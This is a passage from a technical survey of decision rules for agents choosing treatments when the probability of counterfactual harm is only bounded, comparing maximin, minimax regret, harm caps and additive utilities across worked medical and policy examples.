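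Rossetto and Antonucci examine how much one can learn about such questions from observational data and a causal order, which specifies only which variables come before others. Any question about potential outcomes already implies an order, since an action can only affect what comes after it. For ordinary harm, the order is treatment before outcome, and the bounds are the Tian–Pearl bounds for observational data. If the question leaves the order of some variables open, any order consistent with the question gives the same bounds. The linear program can also handle direct and indirect effects by splitting an intermediate outcome into one case for each value of the mediator.

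Their examples concern average effects, but they show how much of the usual precision comes from assumptions beyond the order. In data from a trial of a cholesterol treatment, they bound the treatment's effect on the outcome with the mediator held at one level. These are the bounds in percentage points:

| Assumptions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal order only** | −60 | 69 |
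| **Order and monotonicity** | 0 | 52 |
| **Order and randomised treatment** | −20 | 39 |
| **All three** | 0 | 3.5 |

Rossetto and Antonucci also use the 1970s data on graduate admissions at Berkeley, with the department as the mediator between an applicant's gender and the decision. They group the 294,912 combinations of responses into 60 unknowns. Assuming only the causal order, they find that the average direct effect of gender on admission could be anywhere from −69 to 69 percentage points. A standard model of fairness, which assumes much more about the causal structure, gives a single figure of 4.3 points. They warn that concluding from this small figure that there was no discrimination could be completely wrong, because the figure depends so heavily on the model's assumptions.

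## How should the agent decide when the bounds are wide?

An agent that has used every trial, record and causal assumption available may still have only a wide range for the probability of harm, and it has to choose an action anyway. In the running trial, the action's advantage over the default is

0.3 − λh,

where h is the probability of harm, anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If λ is below 1.5, the advantage is positive for every possible h, so the agent should act and has no need to know h. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that choices should respect dominance, which rules out an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. The difficulty comes when neither option dominates. In the running trial, this happens at every λ above 1.5, including λ = 2, for which the three models with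 identical trial results gave conflicting advice.

### Four rules for the same trial

The agent could assume that h equals its upper bound. Acting is then worth 0.3 − 0.2λ more than the default, so the agent acts only if λ is below 1.5. This is the maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. The default cannot harm anyone relative to itself, so its worst case is its known value of 0.5. The rule therefore chooses the default whenever the bounds don't determine which option is better.

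Minimax regret is less one-sided. An agent's regret is how far its choice falls short of the best choice for the true h, and under this rule the agent picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret from withholding the action is 0.3, which occurs if the action would have harmed nobody. The largest regret from acting is 0.2λ − 0.3, which occurs if h is 0.2. The agent therefore acts if λ is below 3. In general, it chooses as if harm were at the midpoint of its bounds. If outside records narrow the range to between 0.1 and 0.2, as dataset B did earlier, the midpoint rises to 0.15 and the threshold for λ falls to 2.

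An agent with a prior over h could average over it. Because the advantage falls linearly with h, only the prior's mean matters. If all values from 0 to 0.2 are equally likely, the mean is 0.1 and the agent again acts for any λ up to 3. An agent who thinks the same patients tend to do well under both actions might instead spread the probability evenly between 0 and 0.1, and would act for any λ up to 6. More trials of the same kind couldn't settle the disagreement between these priors.

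*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known copula, a formula that joins two marginal distributions with a given strength of association. This in effect puts all the probability on one coupling, which gives the agent a single estimate of harm. If the assumed strength is wrong, the agent can't detect the error from its data.

The fourth rule replaces λ with a cap on the share of people harmed. If the cap is 5% and the action could harm 20% of those who get it, the agent can treat only a quarter of patients, chosen at random.

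| Rule | Harm between 0 and 20% | Harm between 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Upper bound** | acts if λ < 1.5 | acts if λ < 1.5 |
| **Minimax regret** | acts if λ < 3 | acts if λ < 2 |
| **Average, all values equally likely** | acts if λ < 3 | acts if λ < 2 |
| **Cap of 5% on the highest possible harm** | treats 25% of patients | treats 25% of patients |

Treating a randomly chosen share of patients can also reduce regret. With λ = 4, the greatest possible regret is 0.3 if no one is treated and 0.5 if everyone is. Treating a randomly chosen 37.5% of patients lowers it to 0.19. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) notes that maximin and minimax-regret rules, with or without randomisation, can all lead to different decisions, and concludes that a decision rule can be optimal only relative to a chosen criterion.

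Choosing a criterion may still leave the agent with more than one rule. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several rules can share the lowest maximum regret when the agent has only a finite sample. According to the same paper, if the values of both options are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin. The running trial avoids this problem because the agent knows the default's value.

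### When narrower bounds are worth paying for

Below λ = 1.5, no information about h can change the agent's choice, so it shouldn't pay for any. Just above 1.5, the agent might be making the wrong choice, but the loss would be small. Suppose that all values of h from 0 to 0.2 are equally likely. Learning h exactly would then be worth 1.25 extra recoveries per 100 patients at λ = 2, 7.5 at λ = 3 and 3.75 at λ = 6. The value is highest at λ = 3, where the agent is undecided. As λ rises further, the agent becomes more confident in the default, and learning h is less likely to change its choice.

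The value of a piece of information also depends on the agent's decision rule. Dataset B, for example, raises only the lower bound on harm. An agent with λ = 2.5 that minimises maximum regret would act without this dataset but withhold the action with it. An agent that uses the upper bound would withhold the action either way, so it has no reason to collect data that can only raise the lower bound. Both agents would benefit from knowing the patients' ages in the earlier example, which cut the upper bound to 5%. The agent that uses the upper bound would then act for λ up to 6, and the one that minimises maximum regret would act for λ up to 12.

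### Is the upper bound enough?

Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent without a causal model should replace harm in its objective with the upper bound on harm. They say this is enough to ensure the desired degree of harm aversion, because no action will then violate a fixed ratio of harm to benefit.

They are right about a choice between one action and the default. Let H be the upper bound on expected harm. The agent acts only if the gain in expected utility is at least λH. That gain equals expected benefit minus expected harm, and H is at least as large as E[h], so

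E[b] − E[h] ≥ λH ≥ λE[h], and therefore E[b] ≥ (1 + λ)E[h].

With λ = 1 in the running trial, the agent requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. Even in the worst case, the action helps 50% of patients and harms 20%, a ratio of 2.5, so the agent acts under every possible coupling.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a choice between two actions. Treatments 1 and 2 both have a recovery rate of 80%, so both have an upper bound of 20% and a score of 0.8 − 0.2λ. An agent with λ = 1 would be indifferent between them and might give treatment 2, which harms 10% of patients, although treatment 1 cures as many and harms none. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and causes less harm. They point out that taking such an action is incompatible with any positive λ, yet an agent that uses their substitute for harm can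 still take one.

If 19% of patients were allergic to treatment 2 instead of 20%, its recovery rate would be 81% and the upper bound on its harm would be 19%. The agent would then prefer treatment 2 at every λ, even though it would actually harm 9.5% of patients. Compared with treatment 1, it would provide 10.5 percentage points more benefit for 9.5 points more harm. That ratio is about 1.1, but an agent with λ = 1 should require at least 2.

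One of Richens and colleagues' own theorems explains the failure. They prove that for any objective that averages some function of the action, the circumstances and the outcome, some change in the environment would make a strictly harmful action optimal, even if the agent could retrain afterwards. The proof uses the earlier models that differ only in harm, which the objective cannot distinguish. The upper bound is not an average of this kind, but it depends on the same statistics, so the argument also applies to it.

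Minimax regret and harm caps also fail to distinguish between the two treatments if the bounds come only from trials. An agent that averages over a prior could tell them apart if the prior reflects what pharmacologists know about the allergy.

### How the reference policy changes the answer

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, consider rules that treat some kinds of patient and not others. Treatment gains u_g for each patient it helps, loses u_l for each patient it harms, and costs c for everyone who gets it. For patients of one kind, with average treatment effect τ and probability of harm h, the expected gain from treatment is

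u_g τ − (u_l − u_g)h − c.

If u_g is 1 and treatment costs nothing, the formula becomes τ − λh with λ = u_l − 1. It also allows u_l to be smaller than u_g, for someone who thinks failing to save a patient is worse than killing one.

Since h is unknown, Ben-Michael and colleagues look for the rule that minimises the greatest possible loss relative to a reference policy. They consider three references: treating nobody, treating everybody, and an oracle, the best policy for someone who knew h for every kind of patient. In the running trial, these give very different answers:

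| Reference policy | The rule treats patients if |
|---|---|
| **Treat nobody** | λ < 1.5 |
| **Oracle** | λ < 3 |
| **Treat everybody** | the action does better on average, whatever the value of λ ≥ 0 |

The top row is the upper-bound rule and the middle row is minimax regret. λ has no effect in the bottom row. Withholding a treatment loses the most relative to treating everybody when the treatment harms as few patients as the trial data allow, and in the running trial that minimum is zero.

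A hospital that already treats everyone might choose the bottom row, while one that has never used the treatment might choose the top. With λ = 5, the first would go on treating everyone and the second would treat no one, although they have the same evidence and the same aversion to harm.

Maximin has a similar ambiguity. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that it matches the top row if not treating a patient always has a utility of zero, and the bottom row if not treating gains u_l for each patient treatment would have harmed and loses u_g for each patient it would have helped. An agent that knew h would make the same choice under both conventions, because the difference in utility between treating and not treating is the same. A maximin agent has to decide whether to count an avoided harm as a gain.

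### Learning the rule by classification

Ben-Michael and colleagues find such a rule from data by solving a series of classification problems. A first classifier predicts, for each kind of patient, whether recovery under the default or failure under the action is rarer, which determines the upper bound on harm. The greatest possible loss is then a weighted sum of ordinary recovery rates, with no counterfactual terms. The agent gives each past patient a score that is positive when the data favour treatment, then searches for the rule, such as a small decision tree, whose selected patients have the highest total score. If treatment costs nothing, comparing with the oracle takes three preliminary classifiers instead of one.

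The scores have the same kind of double protection against modelling errors as Kallus's estimator. More data reduce the remaining errors but don't identify the coupling. In simulations with up to 10,000 patients, the true regret of the learned rule kept falling when u_l and u_g were equal, but levelled off above zero when they differed.

### Capping the harm rate

Many people would find it easier to name a tolerable harm rate than a value for λ. In *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates*, Wu, Jiang and Luo (2025) maximise the recovery rate subject to a cap on the share of the population harmed. They prove that, if the cap is tight enough to matter, the best rule treats patients for whom τ − βh is positive, where β is the number that makes the harm rate equal to the cap. Setting a cap therefore amounts to choosing a value of λ that depends on the population.

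In the earlier example, the action raises recovery by 10 points among younger patients and cannot harm them. It raises recovery by 50 points among older patients but could harm up to 10% of them. If the highest possible harm is capped at 5%, the agent can treat everyone. If the cap is 2%, it can treat all the younger patients but only 40% of the older ones, and the overall gain falls from 30 points to 15. The tighter cap corresponds to β = 5, the ratio of the older patients' 50-point gain to their highest possible harm of 10%.

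Caps can have odd consequences. If the population consisted only of older patients, a cap of 5% would let the agent treat half of them. Adding an equal number of younger patients, whom the action cannot harm, would let the agent treat every older patient. Under a cap, harm below the limit also doesn't count against a treatment. A treatment that helps 5% of people and harms 4.9% would pass a cap of 5%, but a harm-averse agent with λ above about 0.02 would reject it.

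Since h is usually unknown, Wu, Jiang and Luo offer three ways to apply the cap:

- The pessimistic strategy applies it to the upper bound on harm for each kind of patient.
- The conservative strategy does the same but first trims the highest of these bounds, for example the top 10%.
- The expert strategy assumes a minimum correlation between a patient's two outcomes. In the running trial, a minimum of 0.1 lowers the upper bound from 20% to 8%.

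The conservative strategy does not necessarily keep the true harm rate below the cap with high probability, as has been claimed. Suppose the upper bound on the probability of harm is zero for 90% of patients and 40% for the others. Trimming the top 10% of the bounds would replace the 40% with zero, so the agent would treat everyone whom the action helps on average. The action could then harm 4% of the population, even if the cap were 2%.

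In simulations, the rule that followed average effects harmed about 15% of people. Capping harm at 5% reduced the recovery rate only from about 56% to 52%. Harm under the expert strategy slightly exceeded the cap when the assumed correlation was higher than the true one.

Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, extend caps to several treatments and measure harm relative to whatever each patient gets now. They consider it unrealistic to demand that a policy harm nobody, and ask instead who should switch treatment first. Their priority score is the average gain from switching divided by the highest possible harm. In one of their examples, two groups of patients are on different treatments:

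| Patients | Recovery now | Recovery on the group's best treatment | Average gain | Highest possible harm | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1, treatment 0** | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| **Group 1, treatment 2** | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.25 |
| **Group 2, treatment 0** | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |
| **Group 2, treatment 1** | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6 |

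Group 1 would gain more on average, but group 2 should switch first, because only 5% of its members fail to recover on their best treatment. The agent works down the list until it reaches the cap. Scauda and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the agent can always move patients straight to their group's best treatment without trying an intermediate one. The score, which is 1.5 for the running trial, is also the value of λ at which the upper-bound rule would stop recommending the switch.

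These methods use recovery rates that the agent has to estimate, so sampling error could push harm above the cap. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) presents a method that controls harm in finite samples without assuming that any model of the outcomes is correct. For each new patient, the method tests the hypothesis that treatment would harm them, and treats only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong. The test compares the patient with past patients whom treatment might harm. No one can identify those patients for certain, so the method uses treated patients who did not recover and untreated patients who did. For each kind of patient, it uses the trial arm that gives the clearer indication.

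In a randomised experiment, the probability that a new patient is both treated and harmed then stays below the cap, even if the models are poor. Jin and Egami note that treating a random 5% of people would also satisfy a 5% cap, so how many people benefit still depends on the quality of the models. They apply the method to an AI-powered intervention meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

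### Two analyses of right heart catheterisation

In right heart catheterisation, doctors insert a catheter into the pulmonary artery to help with diagnosis. Two papers, one by Ben-Michael and colleagues and one by Wu, Jiang and Luo, use records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, published by Connors and others in 1996. Doctors had catheterised 2,184 of these patients. Both papers count 30-day survival as success and assume that the records include everything that influenced both the decision whether to catheterise and survival.

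Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that catheterisation raised mortality by 4.5 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 1.2. They set u_g to 1 and varied u_l from 0.5 to 2, which corresponds to λ between −0.5 and 1, and learned small decision trees from ten clinical variables. The trees involve this trade-off:

| Rule | Patients harmed, at most | Patients denied a useful procedure, at most |
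|---|---|---|
| **Catheterise almost nobody** | almost 0% | 25% |
| **Follow average effects (λ = 0)** | 6% | just over 18% |
| **Catheterise almost everybody** | 30% | almost 0% |

Expected mortality was highest when the rule catheterised many patients. It was also higher when the rule catheterised very few than when it followed average effects, so greater caution about harm would have led to more deaths overall.

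A simpler rule used only the estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order. At λ = 0, it catheterised patients without such an order whose chance of survival was below 50%. With treating nobody as the reference, this threshold fell as λ rose, until no patient qualified. The number of patients catheterised under the decision trees changed less with λ when the oracle was the reference.

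Wu, Jiang and Luo compared their capped rules with the doctors' actual decisions, which they estimate harmed between 5.5% and 7.9% of patients, depending on the assumption about the coupling. With a cap of 5%, the pessimistic and conservative rules catheterised about as many patients as the doctors had, 38% to 40%, but with less estimated harm and significantly better estimated survival. A rule that followed average effects catheterised 75%, and its estimated harm was well over the cap. Its estimated survival was not significantly better than that of two other capped rules, one that assumed independence and one that assumed a correlation of at least 0.1. With a cap of 2%, the pessimistic and conservative rules catheterised far fewer patients, while the other two capped rules still catheterised a moderate number.

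Both 5.5% and 7.9% are upper bounds on the share of patients the doctors harmed, so the true share could be below 5%. The 5.5% bound also assumes that the correlation is at least 0.1. Both bounds assume that, among patients with the same records, the doctors' choices were unrelated to how each patient would respond. If doctors noticed things at the bedside that the records omit, they may have withheld the procedure from some of the patients it would have harmed.

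The comparison of survival also depends on modelling, because Wu, Jiang and Luo estimate survival under each rule with the same type of statistical model that they use to choose the patients. According to this model, catheterisation helps 75% of patients on average. For this to be consistent with Ben-Michael and colleagues' overall increase in mortality of 4.5 points, catheterisation would have to raise mortality by at least 18 points among the remaining quarter. That is possible, but a trial should confirm such a large difference before anyone relies on the rule.

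### The cost of caution

Withholding treatment because of harm that may not exist can do a lot of damage. With λ = 2, the upper-bound rule rejects treatment 1, which harms nobody, and forgoes 30 recoveries per 100 patients. Treatments with modest average effects are even less likely to pass. Wu, Jiang and Luo mention a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, in which about 25% of patients died with the drug and 31% without it. From these figures alone, we can't rule out that every patient who died with the drug would have lived without it, so the upper bound on harm is 25%. The upper-bound rule would therefore reject the drug at any λ above 0.24, and minimax regret would reject it at any λ above 0.48.

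Rejecting Xigris would have been the right decision because its estimated average effect was unreliable, and more trials could check that estimate. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2011 because it had failed to show a survival benefit, according to the title of the official notice that Wu, Jiang and Luo cite. The upper bound of 25% was not a good reason to reject the drug, because the bound would have been much the same for one that really did save 6% of patients.

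Postponing the decision also has consequences, because today's patients have to receive something in the meantime. Take an agent with λ = 2 that considers all values of h from 0 to 0.2 equally likely. It loses 0.1 on average for each patient it keeps on the default, while learning h exactly would gain it only 0.0125 for each later patient. Even if the study were free, waiting would be worthwhile only if the results guided treatment for more than eight later patients for each one kept waiting.

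A randomised study reduces the loss from delay, because half of the participants receive the action at once. At λ = 3, treating a random half of patients also minimises the greatest possible regret, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.15. But to learn more about h, the investigators would have to record participants' intended choices or better predictors of recovery.

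## Could the agent pursue an objective that the data do identify?

The rules in the previous section all keep the harm-penalised objective and work around the unknown probability of harm. An agent could instead switch to an objective that a trial can measure. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) work out which objectives qualify. When the agent chooses between one action and the default, every qualifying objective ranks the two options as some ordinary utility would, so none can give extra weight to counterfactual harm.

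### What a trial can measure

Koch and Imai let an agent's utility depend on what it does and on all of a patient's potential outcomes. They assume the data come from a randomised trial, or from records in which similar patients received each treatment for reasons unrelated to how they would respond. Such data identify the expected utility of every policy in every population if and only if the utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a single potential outcome and possibly on the action and the patient's known characteristics. They call these utilities additive.

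Harm aversion fails this test, as an example with two patients shows. One would recover either way, and the other would never recover. If they exchanged their outcomes under the action but kept their outcomes under the default, the action would harm the first patient and help the second. The recovery rates would stay the same, so no trial could detect the exchange. A trial can therefore identify the expected gain from acting only if the total gain for these two patients is the same before and after the exchange. Under the harm-penalised objective, the total is zero before the exchange. Afterwards, the action gains 1 for the patient it helps and loses 1 + λ for the patient it harms, so the total is −λ. The two totals are equal only if λ is zero.

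The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Harm is Y0(1 − Y1), which is 1 for a harmed patient and 0 for everyone else. This expands to Y0 − Y0Y1. A trial gives the average of Y0 but not the average of Y0Y1, which is the share of patients who would recover either way.

Monotonicity reduces the product Y0Y1 to a single outcome. If the action harms nobody, everyone who recovers under the default also recovers under the action, so Y0Y1 equals Y0 and harm is zero. If the action helps nobody, Y0Y1 equals Y1 and harm is Y0 − Y1. Koch and Imai extend this to any number of actions, ordered so that nobody does worse under a later action than an earlier one. With yes-or-no outcomes, a person's type is then the first action, if any, under which they would recover. The share of people who first recover under a given action is that action's recovery rate minus the previous action's. Under this assumption,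 every counterfactual utility is additive.

If an agent only needs to rank its options, its utility may also include a term that combines several potential outcomes, as long as the term is the same whatever the agent does. One example is regret over an individual patient, which is the best outcome any action would have given them minus the outcome they got. In the running example, expected regret is h if the agent acts and 0.3 + h if it doesn't. A trial can measure neither value, but the difference is always 0.3, so an agent that minimises this kind of regret chooses to act, as an expected-utility maximiser would.

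The theorem is about what data can identify in every population, so a trial can still identify the exact probability of harm in special cases. Koch and Imai also provide an algorithm that checks whether a proposed utility is additive by solving a set of linear equations, without any data.

### Two actions and three

An additive utility can still depend on unobserved outcomes. Suppose an agent values a recovery at 1 and subtracts r if the patient would have recovered under the option it rejected. Acting is worth Y1 − rY0, and the default is worth Y0 − rY1. In the running example, these values average 0.8 − 0.5r and 0.5 − 0.8r. The difference is 0.3(1 + r), so the agent acts for any r of zero or more. If the action had a cost, the agent would weigh it against 0.3(1 + r), as if it cared only about actual outcomes and valued each recovery at 1 + r.

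Koch and Imai prove that this happens with every additive utility when there are two actions, however many values the outcome can take. The agent makes only one comparison, and we can sort its terms into those that depend on Y1 and those that depend on Y0. The first set serves as an ordinary utility for acting and the second as an ordinary utility for the default. The equivalence also holds for an agent that averages over a prior or minimises its maximum regret. It can fail for maximin, because a term that the agent can't influence may still change which case is worst.

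An ordinary utility function can make the agent cautious by treating a death after the action as worse than a death under the default. If the extra penalty is λ, acting is worth 0.8 − 0.2λ in the running example, the same as under the upper-bound rule. But this penalty also applies to patients who would have died anyway. Suppose a disease kills every untreated patient, and a drug saves 30% of those who take it. The drug cannot harm anyone, yet the agent would withhold it at any λ above 0.43.

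With three or more actions, additive utilities can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision such as electronic monitoring, or detain them until trial. They assume that detention prevents any new crime. The judge wants to avoid crime but also regrets detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision. This regret depends only on the outcome under supervision, so the utility is additive.

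Suppose that a crime costs 10, supervision costs 3 and detention costs 4, plus another 4 if supervision would have been enough. Of those released without supervision, 40% would commit no crime. The expected costs depend on how many would commit no crime under supervision:

| | 40% commit no crime under supervision | 60% commit no crime under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| **Release** | 6 | 6 |
| **Supervise** | 9 | 7 |
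| **Detain** | 5.6 | 6.4 |

The judge detains in the first case and releases in the second, even though release and detention have the same results in both. With an ordinary utility, the ranking of release and detention could not depend on how well supervision works.

This happens only if the amount of regret depends on what the agent did. If the agent instead subtracts the same r for every rejected action that would have worked, its utility is (1 + r) times the outcome of the chosen action, minus r times the number of actions that would have worked. The agent can't influence that number, so it again behaves as if it had an ordinary utility.

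The extra freedom does not let an additive utility account for harm. The judge might also want to give more weight to a crime by someone released without supervision if supervision would have prevented it. That utility would depend on the product of two outcomes for the same person, one under release and one under supervision, so it would not be additive. An additive utility also cannot be used to distinguish between treatments 1 and 2 by the harm they do, because 80% of patients recover with either.

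### Judging actions by their outcomes alone

Some statisticians think that an agent should not have a counterfactual objective. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn argue that a doctor should estimate a patient's chance of recovery with and without treatment, given what is known about the patient, and choose the option with the higher chance. No other rule based on the same information produces more recoveries. Guessing the patient's two potential outcomes adds nothing, because averaging over the guesses gives the same two chances of recovery. Dawid and Senn also doubt that a patient has two such outcomes before treatment, unless the future is completely determined.

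They apply their argument to the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, of whom the drug saves 49% and kills 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud's reply to Mueller and Pearl relied on knowing which treatment each man would choose, but Dawid and Senn also consider what happens if the doctor doesn't know. A doctor who demands three units of benefit for each unit of harm, which corresponds to λ = 2, would withhold the drug, since 0.49/0.21 is only 2.3. As a result, 21% of the men would survive instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical. (They swap the probabilities of benefit and harm at one point, but this doesn't affect their conclusion.)

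The example shows that harm aversion can lead to far fewer recoveries, but not that it is wrong. Anyone with a positive λ accepts giving up some recoveries to avoid harm, whereas Dawid and Senn's objection assumes that only the number of recoveries matters. The patients may have a better objection. If a patient in the running trial wants only to survive, and nobody can tell how they would respond, they will prefer an 80% chance of recovery to a 50% chance whatever the value of h. A doctor who withholds the treatment for fear of harming such patients overrides the wishes of the people the rule is meant to protect.

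Sarvet and Stensrud argue from medical ethics that we can't simply equate the harm in "first, do no harm" with counterfactual harm. Doctors have a duty not to impose undue risks, and they fulfil it by meeting a standard of due care. If two treatments do equally well in trials, both may meet that standard, even though each might kill some patients whom the other would have saved. A doctor who prescribes either has then done nothing wrong.

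They also question giving extra weight to harm. Withholding a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to a patient it would cure. To value the first more highly, one has to regard giving the drug as acting and withholding it as not acting. That distinction is harder to draw when the default is itself a treatment.

Their alternative, interventionist harm, compares average outcomes among patients with the same relevant features. A feature is relevant if it is known before treatment and we know which option does better, on average, for patients who have it. Whether a treatment is harmful in this sense therefore depends on what doctors know at the time. Until someone invents a test for the allergy to treatment 2, that treatment does no interventionist harm, because it raises the recovery rate from 50% to 80%. Once there is a test, giving treatment 2 to any of the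 20% of patients who are allergic is harmful in this sense, because it lowers their chance of recovery from 50% to zero. This includes patients who would have died anyway. The counterfactual probability of harm is 10% before and after the test is invented.

Interventionist harm is therefore a good guide to what doctors should do with the information they have. But it doesn't capture the idea that, even before the test existed, treatment 2 was killing people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues wanted their agent to take those deaths into account when choosing between treatments 1 and 2.

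### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, describe a case in which extra weight on harm seems absurd. A player has to choose between a default gun that kills with probability 1/6 and a second gun that kills with probability 1/7. Anyone would prefer the second. But suppose switching has utility 0.5 if it saves the player's life and −1 if it kills them. An agent with this utility demands two units of benefit for each unit of harm, so λ is 1.

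Gelman and Mikhaeil assume that the outcomes with the two guns are independent. The probability that the second gun kills a player who would have survived the first is then 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the probability that it saves one who would have died is 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42. The expected utility of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the agent recommends the deadlier gun.

This recommendation depends on how the outcomes are paired. The table repeats the calculation for monotone outcomes, where switching harms nobody, and for the pairing with the most harm:

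| | Independent | Monotone | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survives with either gun** | 30/42 | 35/42 | 29/42 |
| **Saved by switching** | 6/42 | 1/42 | 7/42 |
| **Killed by switching** | 5/42 | 0 | 6/42 |
| **Dies with either gun** | 1/42 | 6/42 | 0 |
| **Expected utility of switching** | −1/21 | 1/84 | −5/84 |

If outcomes are monotone, the agent's preference reverses and it recommends the safer gun. In general, it recommends the safer gun only if switching to it would kill fewer than 1 player in 42.

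Suppose a machine decides at random whether each gun fires. As in the simulations described earlier, the outcomes can be monotone if it uses one random number for both guns, and they are independent if it draws a separate number for each. The agent's recommendation depends on which kind of machine it is, even though the player can't tell and has no reason to care, since the chances of dying are the same either way.

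### Chance and snakebites

Gelman and Mikhaeil want to keep the asymmetric utility for other cases. They propose that when an outcome is random, the agent should replace it with its probability before comparing the two options. Every player then has a 5/6 chance of survival with the first gun and a 6/7 chance with the second. Switching improves everyone's chances by 1/42, so it is worth 0.5 × 1/42 = 1/84. This is the same value as for monotone outcomes, but it doesn't depend on how a player's two outcomes are paired.

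They would not do this in every case with the same survival rates. Suppose a snakebite is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote works for everybody except the 1/6 with a certain genetic condition. A new one works for everybody except the 1/7 with an unrelated condition. A doctor must choose one antidote for all patients. Switching would kill an identifiable set of people, the 5/42 who have only the second condition. Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that an agent with the asymmetric utility would keep the current antidote here, although more people would die than if the doctor switched.

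The agent therefore has to judge which differences in outcome are due to chance and which are due to fixed differences between people. A trial can't distinguish the two, because it would show survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7 in both cases. Even knowing that outcomes are fully determined may not settle the matter. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, but could arrange to lose those with numbers divisible by 7 instead. They suggest that it could make sense to treat the losses as random, because nothing relevant distinguishes these groups of customers.

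Koch and colleagues also point out that the original utility, which gives a value for each combination of life and death, can be extended to probabilities in many ways. One formula gives credit for switching if the second gun has the higher survival probability, which makes the second gun the better choice. Another multiplies the probabilities together, which amounts to assuming independence, and gives −1/21 again. The two formulas agree whenever each gun is certain to kill or certain not to, so a table of utilities for definite outcomes doesn't determine which formula the agent should use.

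They also show that, under mild conditions, this kind of extended utility leads to the same choice between two actions as an ordinary utility. In the roulette example, Gelman and Mikhaeil's method always picks the gun with the higher chance of survival, because the extra weight on harm changes the size of the utility but never its sign.

The extra weight can affect the decision if a policy applies to groups that respond differently. Gelman and Mikhaeil mention a headache treatment that works for some people with migraines but is less effective than the old treatment for other patients. Suppose half of patients have migraines, and the new drug raises their chance of relief from 0 to 40% but lowers everyone else's from 80% to 60%. If the agent treats all variation within each group as chance, the expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. An agent that must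 give everyone the same drug would switch to the new one only if λ were below 1.

A trial that records who has migraines identifies this objective. The theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem covers utilities defined for individual patients, and this penalty depends on the recovery rates of groups. The harm the penalty measures equals Kallus's lower bound, so it can grow when the agent records more characteristics, and it disappears if the agent can give each group the drug that suits that group better.

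### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud raise a problem that would remain even if the agent could measure harm. They invent three ways of treating patients with latent tuberculosis and six possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best:

1. death within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis
5. cure with side effects
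6. cure without side effects

Without treatment, a sixth of patients die (outcome 1) and the rest still have latent tuberculosis (outcome 4). With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5. With weak antibiotics, five-sixths get outcome 3 and a sixth get outcome 6. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds limit how many patients would do better or worse after each switch:

| Switch | Do better | Do worse |
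|---|---|---|
| **From no treatment to strong antibiotics** | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| **From strong to weak antibiotics** | 50% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| **From weak antibiotics to no treatment** | 67% to 83% | 17% to 33% |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever doing so would help at least as many patients as it would harm. The doctor would move patients from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment. Each switch passes the doctor's test under every possible coupling, so uncertainty about the joint distribution does not cause this cycle.

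Once each outcome has a fixed utility, comparing expected utilities can't produce such a cycle. If the utility of each outcome is its number on the list, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. With other utilities that keep the outcomes in the same order, the options can rank in any order. For example, with utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first with 6, followed by weak antibiotics with 5 and no treatment with about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed. The doctor therefore still has to decide how much better one outcome is than another.

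Sawant and Stensrud trace the problem to counting patients without considering how much each gains or loses, so that avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. The doctor also changes the default with each comparison, measuring harm relative to no treatment first, then strong antibiotics, and finally weak ones.

The objective that Richens and colleagues proposed does neither of these things. It subtracts the average utility lost relative to a fixed default, which gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking can't form a cycle. If the default is no treatment, the utilities are the list numbers and outcomes are independent, expected harm is 0.83 for strong antibiotics and 0.69 for weak ones. For any positive λ, the objective ranks giving no treatment first, weak antibiotics second and strong antibiotics last.

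However, a harm-averse agent's choice depends on the default. All three options have the same expected utility, so any switch has equal expected benefit and harm, and the agent stays with whichever treatment it starts from. The tuberculosis example is therefore a good argument against comparing treatments by how many patients would do better on each, and against changing the default from one comparison to the next. It is a weaker argument against penalising expected harm.

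### Can a preference about harm be coherent?

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities like theirs violate the axioms of classical decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The axioms require that an agent can compare any two gambles and that its preferences between them do not form cycles. Mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which one the agent prefers, and a sufficiently small change in the probabilities must not reverse a strict preference. An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility.

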